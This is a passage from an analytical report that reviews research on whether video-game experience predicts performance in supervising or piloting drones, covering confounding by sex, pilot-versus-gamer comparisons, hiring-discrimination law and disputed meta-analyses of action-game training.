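Sex, gaming and performance all correlate with one another in Lin's data, so sex may be a confounder behind the link between the other two. One way to remove its influence is to calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely gaming and performance are related among people of the same sex:

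partial r = (r_GP − r_SG × r_SP) / √((1 − r_SG²)(1 − r_SP²))

Here G is gaming, S is sex and P is performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gaming and performance correlate at 0.30, sex and gaming at 0.50, and sex and performance at 0.30. Sex can account for 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 of the gaming correlation, which leaves a numerator of 0.15. The denominator is √(0.75 × 0.91), or about 0.83, so the adjusted correlation is about 0.18. Gaming explained 9% of the variance in performance before the adjustment and about 3% after it.

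The published figures for Lin's experiment allow a rough version of the same calculation. Sex correlated at about 0.30 with accuracy on the tank task and at about 0.6 with gaming expertise. If gaming is measured by expertise in action games other than shooters, its correlation with accuracy is about 0.25 when sex is held constant, while the correlation between sex and accuracy is only 0.10 when gaming is held constant. This agrees with Lin's conclusion. But if gaming is measured by expertise in games generally, the two correlations are 0.15 and 0.16, and neither is significant. Whether gaming seems to matter more than sex therefore depends on which question about gaming the researcher uses.

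The sample is also small for this kind of analysis. A correlation of 0.30 in 101 people has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.47, so by Taylor and Russell's tables, the gaming question could be anything from nearly useless to very helpful. The adjusted correlation of 0.18 would have an interval from just below zero to about 0.36. The lack of a significant disadvantage for women is likewise consistent with a small disadvantage or a small advantage.

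### Controlling for a step on the causal path

Holding ability constant can remove a real effect of gaming when ability is a mediator, meaning that gaming affects the result by changing ability.

Suppose that playing games improves spatial ability (the skill of picturing and mentally rotating shapes, positions and routes), and that spatial ability improves supervision. Gaming and spatial ability correlate at 0.50, and spatial ability and performance at 0.60. If gaming helps in no other way, its correlation with performance is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Holding spatial ability constant reduces this to zero, because the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0. A researcher might conclude that gaming has no effect, although in this example the entire 0.30 correlation comes from gaming improving spatial ability.

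Now suppose that people learn nothing from games and that those with high spatial ability just enjoy them more. The three correlations could be the same, and the partial correlation would again be zero, but this time it would be correct to conclude that gaming does nothing. The researcher therefore needs other evidence to tell whether gaming affects ability or ability affects gaming.

Sex is easier to deal with. Gaming does not change a person's sex, so holding sex constant can't hide an effect that gaming has through it. However, sex could well affect performance through gaming, since boys may play more and learn something useful from it. The finding that women show no disadvantage when gaming is held constant therefore applies to women who have played as much as the men they are compared with, and the sample had few such women. An employer who tested these students on the tank task would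 still have seen a gap of six percentage points between men and women. If gaming did cause that gap, training might close it.

### Spatial ability and route planning

In 2008, another group at the same university tested whether spatial ability is such a step. For *The Role of Spatial Ability in the Relationship Between Video Game Experience*, Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues put 120 students into 60 teams of two. One member planned routes for a ground vehicle and the other for an uncrewed aircraft, on a shared map of a town that the researchers had built at 1:35 scale. Assistants moved the vehicles along these routes to imitate automation, so the participants did no steering. Team members shared a score, which was the number of objectives that the right kind of vehicle reached.

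Participants rated their familiarity with video games of any type from 1 to 6 and took a standard test of spatial visualisation. The researchers then checked whether gaming predicted the routes, whether it predicted spatial ability, and whether its link with the routes shrank once they included spatial ability.

| | Ground-vehicle operators | Aircraft operators |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming and route score | 0.42 | 0.19 |
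| Gaming and spatial ability | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Spatial ability and route score | 0.55 | 0.17 |

For the ground-vehicle operators, all three conditions held. Including spatial ability halved the weight of gaming from 0.42 to 0.21, which was no longer significant (p < 0.08). For the aircraft operators, neither gaming nor spatial ability significantly predicted the team's score, so there was no link for spatial ability to explain. Schuster and colleagues point out that no-fly zones left the aircraft few possible routes, which gave good planners little chance to show their skill. With only 60 teams, chance could also account for the difference between 0.42 and 0.19.

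The paper attributes the ground-vehicle result to "increased spatial visualization ability". But the researchers measured each person's spatial ability only once and did nothing to change it, so they could not observe an increase. If people with good spatial ability both play more games and plan better routes, including spatial ability in the analysis would weaken the link between gaming and performance, just as it would if gaming improved spatial ability. Sex could also contribute to all three correlations, and the analysis did not include it.

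More elaborate statistics on the same measurements would not solve this problem. Schuster and colleagues recommend an experiment that changes how much people play. That experiment would only partly test whether games improve routes by improving spatial ability, because games might improve both but improve the routes for a different reason, such as comfort with maps on a screen.

### What screening on gaming would do to applicants

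An employer may not care why gamers do better, as long as they do, but a gaming requirement would exclude many more women than men. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants meet it. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is then 0.33. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign that a selection method may be discriminatory. To reach 0.80, at least 48% of the women would have to pass.

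These invented rates may overstate how many women would pass. If the expertise ratings in Lin's experiment followed a bell curve, a cutoff that 60% of the men passed would have admitted only about 11% of the women.

The main US law here is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it covers both intentional discrimination, called disparate treatment, and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Disparate impact can be unlawful even without intent, and a gaming requirement would raise this issue.

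Federal support for disparate-impact claims weakened sharply in 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, was interpreting the law unconstitutionally. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 and contain the four-fifths rule. By October, the EEOC had submitted a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. TrustList, a small news site, then reported in *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* that the commissioners had voted 2–1 for withdrawal on 8 December.

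Withdrawing the guidelines does not repeal the statute, which still provides for disparate-impact liability. The law firm Hinckley Allen describes the Justice Department's opinion as non-binding. According to another law firm, Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders dispute the opinion, arguing that Supreme Court decisions over many years have found no constitutional conflict in enforcing these provisions. Experts interviewed in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep comparing pass rates and validating their tests.

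The opinion would make a gaming requirement easier to defend. Religion Clause (2026), a legal blog, quotes its main conditions. Under the opinion, courts should presume that a selection practice is related to the job unless it is irrational or arbitrary. A correlation with simulator scores would probably meet that standard. But a rejected applicant could still win by showing, among other things, that another practice would serve the employer equally well with less disparate impact.

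An employer could test the skill directly by training applicants on a simulator for an hour and scoring them on the tank task. This should be more exact than selecting by gaming experience, because even the best gaming measure correlated at only 0.37 with accuracy on that task. Applicants would pass or fail on how well they spot the tanks, so a woman who has never played video games could still qualify.

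A direct test might still fail the four-fifths rule. If accuracy scores in Lin's experiment followed a bell curve, a cutoff that 60% of the men passed would admit about 35% of the women on the tank task, a ratio of 0.58, and about 50% on the diamond task, a ratio of 0.83. Both percentages are far higher than the 11% who would pass on gaming expertise, but the employer would still have to show that the job requires telling similar tanks apart. Giving everyone more practice before the test might narrow the gap further, if part of it comes from unfamiliarity with this kind of screen.

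## Gamers compared with pilots

Lin, Clare and Schuster each asked participants how much they played video games. Other researchers have compared gamers with pilots, which is closer to the choice an employer faces when deciding where to recruit. Gamers are used to working from a screen alone. Pilots know the instruments and the rules of the air, but they also learn to fly by engine noise, vibration and the feel of the aircraft, none of which reaches a remote operator.

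### Decisions on a simulated cargo flight

In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) compared four groups of 15 people: professional pilots, private pilots, gamers, and controls who neither flew nor played video games. Everyone watched a 33-minute video of one uncrewed cargo aircraft flying itself from Liverpool to Blackpool. The video stopped 21 times, seven times each for events of low, medium and high danger. At each stop, participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three responses and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The options always included leaving the automation in control and taking over. Two experts on uncrewed aircraft had agreed on the best answers.

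This task involves supervision rather than steering, but it leaves out much of a supervisor's work. Participants watched only one aircraft, and they didn't have to detect problems themselves because the pause alerted them.

| | Controls | Gamers | Private pilots | Professional pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 39.4 | 21.7 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Correct decisions, out of 21 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 15.7 |
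| Correct high-danger decisions, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Same correlation, high danger only | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but this is far from showing that gamers are as good as professional pilots. With 15 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it was about three decisions out of 21 or more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between professional pilots and gamers runs from about 0.9 decisions in the gamers' favour to 2.6 in the pilots'. The gamers' small lead over the controls came almost entirely from the low-danger decisions.

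Professional pilots and gamers were significantly more confident than the controls. Confidence is useful in a supervisor if it is higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, so Wheatcroft and colleagues calculated how closely each person's confidence tracked their accuracy. The link weakened in most groups as the danger rose, but held steady among gamers. The paper concludes that gamers are the least likely to be overconfident, and Medical Xpress' *Do video game players make the best unmanned pilots?* (2017), a University of Liverpool press release, repeated this conclusion.

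The evidence for this is weak. The groups did not differ significantly in how well confidence tracked accuracy, either overall (p = 0.405) or in how that relationship changed with danger (p = 0.249). Each person's high-danger correlation is also based on only seven decisions.

The correlation between confidence and accuracy does not measure overconfidence. Someone who rates their confidence at 10 for every right answer and 9 for every wrong one has a perfect correlation but is still far too sure of the wrong answers. Overconfidence can be estimated by treating a confidence rating of 8.2 out of 10 as 82% and comparing it with the share of correct decisions. By this measure, gamers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, professional pilots' by 11, controls' by 6 and private pilots' by 4. The comparison is rough because nobody asked the participants for probabilities,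 but it does not support the idea that gamers are unusually modest.

Wheatcroft and colleagues also report that people were much more confident when they left the aircraft in control than when they took over, with average scores of 38.3 and 16.3. They see this as possible evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking or to miss what the automation does not flag. But these scores are sums of ratings, and they seem to cover different numbers of decisions. At low danger, professional pilots averaged 43.6 for automated decisions, which takes at least five ratings, and 19.2 for manual ones, which takes at least two. There were seven decisions at each level of danger, so five must have been automated and two manual. Dividing by those numbers gives an average confidence at low danger of 7.8 for automated decisions and 8.6 for manual ones.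 At high danger, the averages were 7.5 and 7.4. Participants were apparently not much more confident in automated decisions than in manual ones at either level.

No personality measure predicted accuracy in this experiment. People who scored high on neuroticism were less confident (−0.42) and conscientious people were more confident (0.37), and the paper recommends selecting for low neuroticism and high conscientiousness. On this evidence, selecting that way would produce supervisors who are more confident in their decisions but no more accurate.

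It is also unclear which games the gamers had played. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?*, they had experience of flight simulation, but the paper's description of the participants does not mention this. If they did have that experience, they may have recognised the six flight instruments on the screen, and the result would be weak evidence about people who play shooters or strategy games.

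### Flying one aircraft by hand

*Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of research on drone pilots, describes a similar comparison that McKinley and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory published in 2011. They tested 10 experienced pilots, 10 experienced gamers and 10 controls. The pilots were no better than the gamers at landing a simulated drone. In a war game that demanded quick responses to many incoming threats, the gamers beat both other groups.

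Accounts of the remaining tasks differ. Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, a US Navy paper, write that an earlier report on this work showed that gamers matched or beat pilots. But Potdar and Dattel (2024), in *The Transferability of Pilots’ Video Gaming Experience*, write that pilots did significantly better on tasks that involved managing several things at once, while gamers were better at finding, identifying and tracking targets. The difference matters because managing several things at once is a large part of supervising a fleet. Each group had 10 people, so neither advantage is well established.

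Potdar and Dattel's own experiment separates the effect of gaming from that of flight training more clearly, because all 62 participants held at least a private pilot's licence. Half played action video games (games that demand quick responses to many moving objects) for at least five hours a week, and half hardly played. They flew a simulated drone by hand through a course of 19 gates. Occasionally the screen froze and they answered a question about the situation, such as how many gates were left. On average, gamers answered 3.7 of the six questions correctly and non-gamers 2.8, and gamers also answered faster.

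The two groups crashed about equally often, but more gamers finished the course. The published statistics imply that 15 of 31 gamers finished, compared with 7 of 31 non-gamers. None of the ten women finished, and seven of them were in the non-gamer group. Among the men alone, 15 of 28 gamers and 7 of 24 non-gamers finished, a difference that is no longer significant (p is about 0.08).

The largest gaps come from the University of Cádiz, where Ramallo-Luna, González-Torre and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Advantage in the sky. Gaming Expertise and Operational Efficiency*, tested 22 people who played at least five hours a week and 29 who played less or not at all. None had flown a drone. After 12 minutes of instruction and practice, they worked through 24 exercises with a simulated quadcopter and a real radio controller, including hovering, flying in squares and landing. Gamers took 28 minutes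 on average and non-gamers 56. Gamers made about 16 errors and non-gamers about 64. (The paper's table gives 27.64 errors for the gamers, but this repeats their time in minutes, and their errors on the five groups of exercises add up to 15.7.)

Participants then rated their workload on six scales. The gamers' overall score was 39.7 out of 100 and the non-gamers' was 54.9. The gaps were widest on the scales for frustration and for how well the task had gone, and there was no real difference on physical demand. Ramallo-Luna and colleagues suggest that gamers tolerate fatigue better, but a simpler explanation is that the gamers found the task easier, since they had finished in half the time with a quarter of the errors. A lower workload rating for an easier task doesn't show that they could endure more of it.

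A radio controller has two thumbsticks, much like a gamepad. About 41% of the gamers mainly played with a controller and another half used several devices, so many of them had probably spent years practising the movements the exercises required. Even if the gap is real, it may therefore not be evidence of a difference in attention or judgement.

### Supervising several

Only one of these comparisons clearly involved many aircraft. In Devlin and Riggs (2018), *The effect of video game experience and the ability to handle workload*, 21 people managed up to 16 simulated aircraft on a system that the US Air Force uses to develop control screens. The workload was low, high, rising gradually or rising suddenly. People who called themselves gamers were more accurate overall. But Ramallo-Luna and colleagues, who describe the experiment in more detail, report that gamers and non-gamers did not differ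 during the changes in workload. Those changes matter because a supervisor's workload can rise suddenly when several vehicles need help at once. However, the experiment could easily have missed a difference because it had only 21 participants.

In *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload*, Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues (2022) measured how often people played games on a scale instead of dividing them into groups. Their 49 participants each flew nine simulated search-and-rescue missions. Those who played more did better on several measures and reported a lower workload. As in Lin's experiment, nearly all the differences between men and women disappeared once the researchers controlled for gaming. The abstract doesn't give the number of aircraft, so the result can't count as evidence about supervising several.

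Nine missions are enough to see whether an early advantage from familiarity with the screen fades. An employer would learn more from that than from the overall correlation. There is a hint of this in an earlier experiment with a search-and-rescue simulator, Ferraro, Christy and Mouloua's *Stealth Adapt* (2017). People's workload ratings changed as they repeated the task, and familiarity with particular interfaces seemed to help predict how well they did.

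| Study | People | Aircraft per person | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatcroft and colleagues | 60 | One, flying itself | Accuracy of decisions; self-rated confidence |
| McKinley and colleagues | 30 | One in the landing task | Performance |
| Potdar and Dattel | 62 | One, flown by hand | Performance; answers about the situation |
| Ramallo-Luna and colleagues | 51 | One, flown by hand | Errors and time; self-reported workload |
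| Devlin and Riggs | 21 | Up to 16 | Accuracy |
| Ferraro and colleagues | 49 | Not given in the abstract | Performance; self-reported workload and stress |

### Why ready-made groups mislead

People recruited as gamers usually know why the researchers want them. They may expect to do well and try harder, while people recruited for having no relevant experience may expect to do badly. Asking participants about gaming can have the same effect. Ferraro's participants reported their gaming before the missions, which could have reminded the gamers that they were expected to do well. Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting without mentioning games and asking about them at the end.

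The gamers in the Liverpool experiment were on average 24 years younger than the professional pilots and 18 years younger than the controls. Any difference between gamers and controls could therefore reflect the difference between students and middle-aged people rather than the effect of gaming. Age could also hide an advantage of gaming. If older people make better decisions about risk, gaming may have helped the gamers come as close to the older participants as they did. Statistical adjustment could do little to separate the effects of age and gaming, because each group had only 15 people and the gamers and professionals hardly overlapped in age.

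Comparing keen gamers with people who never play also exaggerates how well gaming predicts performance, because it leaves out everyone in between. If gaming and performance correlate at 0.30 among all applicants, but researchers test only the quarter who play most and the quarter who play least, the correlation in their sample will be about 0.37. If they test only the top and bottom tenths, it will be about 0.48. (This is the reverse of range restriction, and the figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve.) By Taylor and Russell's method, an employer who believed the 0.48 and hired the top 20% of applicants would expect about 77% of them to succeed, when the true figure would be 67%.

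Small groups add to the exaggeration because only large differences reach significance in them. In a sample of 49, a correlation must be at least 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.20, every significant positive result from a sample of that size will overstate it.

### Gamers in the war in Ukraine

Without waiting for better studies, Russia and Ukraine have both recruited gamers to fly drones, and the US Army has created a new drone speciality. Many of the drones in the war in Ukraine are small commercial quadcopters, which soldiers use to find targets, direct artillery and drop munitions. First-person-view flight is obviously similar to a video game, because the pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera and steers by hand.

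Recruitment campaigns show that commanders believe gamers make good pilots. They may be right, but they could keep believing this without much evidence. Instructors are likely to remember the gamer who became an outstanding pilot and forget the gamers who failed the course. Because most young men who volunteer to fly drones have played games, many of the best and worst pilots will be gamers even if gaming makes no difference.

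To measure the link between gaming and performance as a pilot, an army would have to record how much each recruit played before training and then compare their results, including those of dropouts. Successful strikes also depend on the drone, the weather, enemy jamming and the number of targets in that part of the front, so the army would need to compare pilots who flew in similar conditions. Course results would be a fairer test, though they reflect performance on the job less directly.

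### From flying to supervising

Even a strong link between gaming and strikes would be weak evidence about supervising a vehicle network. A first-person-view pilot watches one video feed and continuously corrects one aircraft, and usually sees a mistake within seconds. A supervisor divides attention among many vehicles, leaves most of them alone, and may not notice a problem with one for several minutes. The habit of constant correction could do harm, for instance with robot swarms that respond better when the operator waits between commands.

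The arithmetic of correlations makes the same point. Suppose that gaming correlates at 0.50 with skill at flying by hand, and that skill at flying by hand correlates at 0.30 with skill at supervising. The correlation between gaming and supervising could then be anything from

0.50 × 0.30 − √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.30²)) = −0.68

to 0.98, which is the same sum with a plus sign. If gaming helps supervisors only through whatever the two jobs have in common, the correlation is 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, and gaming explains about 2% of the differences between supervisors.

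Nobody seems to know how closely the two skills are related, but the Navy's job analyses suggest that they differ a good deal. Pagan and colleagues compared the traits that experts rated as important for student pilots of crewed aircraft with those for operators of the Navy's uncrewed aircraft, which people mostly control by pointing and clicking. Hand-eye coordination, manual dexterity, control precision and the ability to coordinate several limbs all scored at least 4.4 out of 5 for the student pilots, but none was among the 42 traits rated important for the operators. Dependability ranked first on the operators' list, followed by understanding spoken information and accountability, while reaction time ranked 38th.

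These are opinions about particular aircraft, and experts on first-person-view drones would surely rank hand-eye coordination much higher. Torrence and colleagues warn that traits that predict success with one uncrewed system may not predict it with another. Hand flying may still matter to a supervisor who has to rescue a vehicle when its automation fails, as the pilots in Xu's simulation sometimes had to. An employer could teach that skill separately or leave such rescues to a specialist.

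Researchers could directly and fairly cheaply test whether gaming predicts how well people supervise drones after accounting for their flying skill. They could have the same people fly one drone by hand and supervise a dozen on another day, with enough practice at both, and ask about gaming only afterwards.

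## Trials that assign people to play action games

An employer who cannot find enough gamers could try to train some. If action games build skills that supervisors use, people who have never played could acquire those skills in a few weeks, and a gaming requirement would exclude applicants who only needed practice. The comparisons described so far cannot show whether games build these skills, because the gamers in them had chosen to play and may already have had the skills.

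In a randomised trial, researchers recruit people who rarely play action games, test them, randomly assign each one to an action game or another activity, and test everyone again weeks later. The groups differ beforehand only by chance, so if one improves more than the other, the cause is either what people did between the tests or luck. Such a trial tests whether games build the skill, but not the other explanations for gamers' higher scores.

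### What the control group should do

The simplest control group does nothing between the two tests. This accounts for the improvement that comes from taking a test twice, but the players also get weeks of attention from the researchers, a regular commitment and a reason to expect better scores. Any of these could make them try harder on the second test.

Most researchers therefore give the control group a slower game, such as *Tetris* or *The Sims*, but this does not fully equalise the groups' expectations. The psychologists Walter Boot and Daniel Simons showed people videos of either an action game or one of these two slower games and asked which mental abilities playing it would improve. According to Popular Science's *The Major Flaw In Brain Training Studies* (2013), people adjust their expectations when they notice which treatment they are getting. Participants in a game trial can see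 which game they are playing, whereas patients in a drug trial can't tell a sugar pill from the drug. Researchers can at least ask participants what they expect and choose a control game that raises similar expectations about the final test.

The control game may also improve the skills being tested. Bediou, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis of action video game impact on perceptual, attentional, and cognitive skills*, point out that *Tetris* improves spatial ability. In the one unpublished trial in their analysis, *Tetris* players improved more on the spatial tests than action game players did. An action game could therefore seem to have no effect on spatial ability only because the control game improved it too.

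### Fifty hours of action games and a simulated cockpit

The trial closest to supervisory work is *Improving multi-tasking ability through action videogames*, by Chiappe and colleagues (2013). Two groups of people with no experience of action games took the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer test that simulates a flight crew's duties. One group then played action games for at least five hours a week for ten weeks, and both groups took the test again.

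Participants do the battery's four tasks at the same time. The two primary tasks are keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick and switching pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level. The two secondary tasks are watching for warning lights and out-of-range gauges, and answering radio messages addressed to the participant's own aircraft.

The players improved on the secondary tasks without getting worse on the primary ones. Chiappe and colleagues conclude that action games increase attentional capacity. The result is encouraging for supervisors, who also have to notice a light or a message while busy with something else. For example, the operators in the MIT simulator had to answer chat messages during replanning, and Lin's participants had to click on warning lights while they sorted tanks.

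Yet the games had no apparent effect on how players rated their own workload and situation awareness. If the players had gained spare capacity, the same test would probably have felt easier. They may instead have become quicker at spotting changes at the edge of the screen, which would help with monitoring gauges and lights but less with deciding which of a dozen vehicles needs attention. The abstract also reports no gain in tracking, which is a little surprising because much of playing a shooter involves keeping a moving target centred.

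The strength of the trial's evidence depends on the control group. The abstract mentions neither random assignment nor a game for that group to play. If its members only waited ten weeks, expectations could explain part of the difference between the groups. The battery also represents one aircraft, which the participant partly steers, so even a flawless trial would not show whether the benefit extends to a fleet that flies itself.

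An employer could instead have trainees spend the 50 hours on the supervision software itself. Chiappe and colleagues did not compare action games with practice on the test battery.

### Space Fortress and the Israeli Air Force

Psychologists at the University of Illinois built the game *Space Fortress* to study how people learn. The player steers a ship that drifts without friction, fires at a fortress in the middle of the screen and dodges its shells. At the same time, the player has to identify mines as friend or foe and watch for symbols that can earn a bonus. Beginners usually can't manage all this at once.

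Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of skill from a computer game trainer to flight*, used the game Space Fortress to train cadets at the Israeli Air Force flight school. They compared teaching the specific skills needed to play well with training the cadets' general ability to cope with heavy demands on their attention. One way to train attention in this game is to have people concentrate on different parts of it in turn, so that they learn how favouring one part worsens their performance on another. Learning to shift attention flexibly in this way also makes people better at the game, according to the *Space Fortress* entry in Cognitive Atlas, an online database of psychological tasks.

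The same entry reports that flight students who trained on the game did better on real flight tests than a control group that did not, and were more likely to be selected to continue as pilots. Gopher, quoted in Isegoria's *Cognitive Training* (2013), put the improvement in flight performance at 30% after ten hours of play. The selection result is easier to interpret, because it is unclear what a 30% improvement in flight performance means. The control group had no substitute game, so the trained cadets may also have been more confident or more motivated. If the instructors knew who had trained, that could also have influenced their ratings. Long after the experiment, Gopher supervised research at IntelliGym, which sells game-based training to athletes.

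Ten hours of a computer game appears to have improved performance in a real aircraft, which is more than most researchers on game training have tried to show. But the game was fairly similar to the job. Psychologists speak of near transfer when practice on one task improves performance on a similar one, and far transfer when the two have little in common. *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability* (Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet, 2018) traces the usual explanation to Thorndike and Woodworth, who proposed in 1901 that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share. *Space Fortress* and flying share quite a few: in both, a person steers a craft by hand, allows for its momentum, and keeps track of several other things under time pressure. Gopher and colleagues justified the choice of game by analysing which skills flying requires.

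Far transfer is much harder to get. Sala and colleagues describe a student who went from repeating 7 digits from memory to repeating 82 after 44 weeks of practice. His memory for consonants did not improve, because he had learned a method for remembering numbers and his memory in general was no better. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues) reports the same pattern across recent reviews of mental training, with benefits that hardly extend beyond the trained task and others like it.

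The cadets' result therefore supports training future pilots on a game designed around flying. The attention training looks promising for supervisors, who also have to decide what to neglect for the moment. A similar trainer for them would replace steering with watching over several semi-independent vehicles that occasionally need help. It would not have to look realistic. Gopher argues, in remarks quoted by Isegoria, that a simple environment may even be better than an elaborate simulator, because trainees can pick up habits from simulated details that don't exist in the real task.

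### The dispute over general gains

Commercial action games could help supervisors if they improve attention in general, even though they were not designed for any job. Psychologists have long disputed whether they do. The dispute began with a 2003 study by Green and Bavelier, in which people who played a shooter for ten hours improved more on tests of spatial attention than people who played a control game.

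Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give the gain in standard deviations, written g. If g is 0.30, the average person in the trained group scores higher than about 62% of the control group, and this rises to about 74% if g is 0.64. The table gives the main estimates for action games, with 95% confidence intervals for the trials in brackets.

| Meta-analysis | Players compared with others | Trials: action game compared with another game |
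|---|---|---|
| Bediou and colleagues, 2018 | 0.55 | 0.34 (0.09 to 0.59) |
| Sala and colleagues, 2018 | 0.40 | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) |
| Hilgard and colleagues, 2019 (the trials from Bediou's 2018 analysis, corrected for publication bias) | not part of the reanalysis | 0.16 (−0.09 to 0.42) |
| Bediou and colleagues, 2023 | 0.64 | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.50) |

Wherever figures are available for both groups, existing players have a larger advantage than people whom researchers assigned to play. Self-selection could explain this difference, but existing players have also played far longer. Someone who plays five hours a week plays for 260 hours in a year, while the trials in the 2023 analysis lasted between 8 and 50 hours. If the benefit keeps growing with practice, existing players would be further ahead even if ability had nothing to do with who takes up games.

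Motivation may also explain part of the players' advantage. *Effects of Action Video Game Play on Cognitive Skills*, the 2023 analysis by Bediou, Rodgers and colleagues, found an advantage of 0.65 in studies that openly recruited gamers and 0.44 in studies whose participants did not know that gaming mattered. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), but it is consistent with people trying harder when they are recruited as gamers.

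The meta-analyses disagree partly because they include different trials. Bediou's group counts only first- and third-person shooters as action games. It requires at least eight hours of training spread over at least eight days, and a final test at least a day after the last session, so that excitement from playing doesn't affect the results. Sala and colleagues also count racing games such as *Mario Kart*, and they include older people, children and much shorter training. These broader criteria could dilute the effect, but the length of training made no detectable difference in their analysis (p = 0.83). In the 2018 analysis by Bediou and colleagues, longer training was associated with larger gains, but this association disappeared when the researchers accounted for which laboratory had run each trial, because a single laboratory had run all the trials of more than 30 hours.

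The outcomes differ as well. Sala's 0.10 is an average over tests of visual attention, spatial ability, memory and cognitive control (skills such as switching between tasks and suppressing a wrong response). The gain for visual attention alone was 0.22, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.38. This is close to the 0.31 that Bediou and colleagues found in 2018 for deliberately directed attention, so the two sides are closer on the ability that matters most to supervisors than the titles of their papers suggest.

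In the same paper, however, action games gave no advantage in visual attention (−0.01) in trials where the control group played nothing. It is hard to see why a game would improve attention compared with playing *The Sims* but not compared with playing nothing. The two sets of trials may have differed in quality, or the gain over slower games may be partly due to publication bias.

The sharpest disagreement is about the results missing because of publication bias. Trials in this field typically have 15 people in each group, so a difference has to be about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. If the true gain is 0.10 standard deviations and journals publish mainly significant results, a meta-analysis that averages those results will greatly overestimate the gain.

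In 2018, Bediou and colleagues corrected for publication bias using trim and fill, a method that checks whether small trials with poor results seem to be missing, adds imaginary ones to restore the balance, and recalculates the average. This reduced the gain by about a third. Hilgard, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Overestimation of Action-Game Training Effects*, reanalysed the same trials and argued that trim and fill corrects too little. They also used a selection model, which estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published, and got the 0.16 in the table. A method that uses only the significant results gave 0.11, with an even wider interval.

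Another method fits a line relating each trial's gain to its precision, then extends the line to an imaginary trial with no sampling error. It gave an estimate of −1.69, which would mean that action games do enormous harm compared with slower ones. Neither Bediou's group nor Hilgard and colleagues took that literally. Bediou's group took it as a sign that the method had broken down, while Hilgard and colleagues took it as a sign of severe bias, because the line would be that steep only if small trials had reported much bigger gains than large ones. Both could be right. The two milder estimates, 0.16 and 0.11, do not show that games are useless either, because their intervals include both zero and the original 0.34.

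Hilgard and colleagues also found that much of the apparent benefit came from the laboratory of Daphne Bavelier, a senior author of both of Bediou's meta-analyses. Its trials showed an average gain of 0.92, compared with 0.22 for trials from other laboratories. Some of the laboratory's articles had reported different tests of the same people without saying so. Three of them, on sharpness of vision, tracking several moving objects and spotting things at the edge of view, came from a single group of participants, so readers would have counted one successful experiment as three. After seeing a draft of this criticism, Bediou's group published a correction that treated overlapping groups as related.

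The 2023 analysis improves on the earlier one. Bediou and colleagues published their plan in advance and treated results from the same people as one sample. They also checked whether participants' expectations could explain the gain. Participants can easily guess that gamers should respond faster, but are less likely to guess that gamers should lose less time when switching between tasks. The gain was 0.50 on simple scores, such as response speed, and 0.25 on comparisons between conditions, such as the time lost when switching. Both were significant, but the second figure is probably safer because expectations are less likely to have inflated it.

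But 78 of the update's 91 results from trials were already in the 2018 analysis, so the update is not independent confirmation. The paper reports a total of 2,739 participants in 18 separate samples, but it probably counts people again for every test they took, because the total is almost exactly 30 per result. Eighteen samples of about 30 would include only about 540 people.

The update detected no significant publication bias in the trials, but this is weak evidence that there was none. Its main test measures how steeply the reported gains rise as studies get less precise. The slope was about the same for the trials (2.12) as for the comparisons of players with non-players (2.10), where the test clearly detected bias. There were too few trials for the slope to reach significance. The two main correction methods again give very different corrected gains, 0.33 and −0.48.

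Researchers on both sides have a stake in the result. Bavelier founded and advises Akili Interactive, a company that develops games as medical treatments. Sala is an author of both the reanalysis and an earlier analysis that found very little effect.

A 2026 meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues in *Acta Psychologica* covers studies from 2005 to 2025 with 14,245 participants, according to Jordan News' *20-Year Study Finds Video Games May Provide Measurable Benefits for Brain Function*. Controlled training trials again showed the smallest effects, with a clear improvement only in memory, as Associated Press of Pakistan's *Video games might modestly sharpen your memory and other cognitive skills* reports. The type of game made no significant difference, according to EMJ's *Video Games Linked to Better Cognitive Ability*, so the result doesn't support choosing action games in particular.

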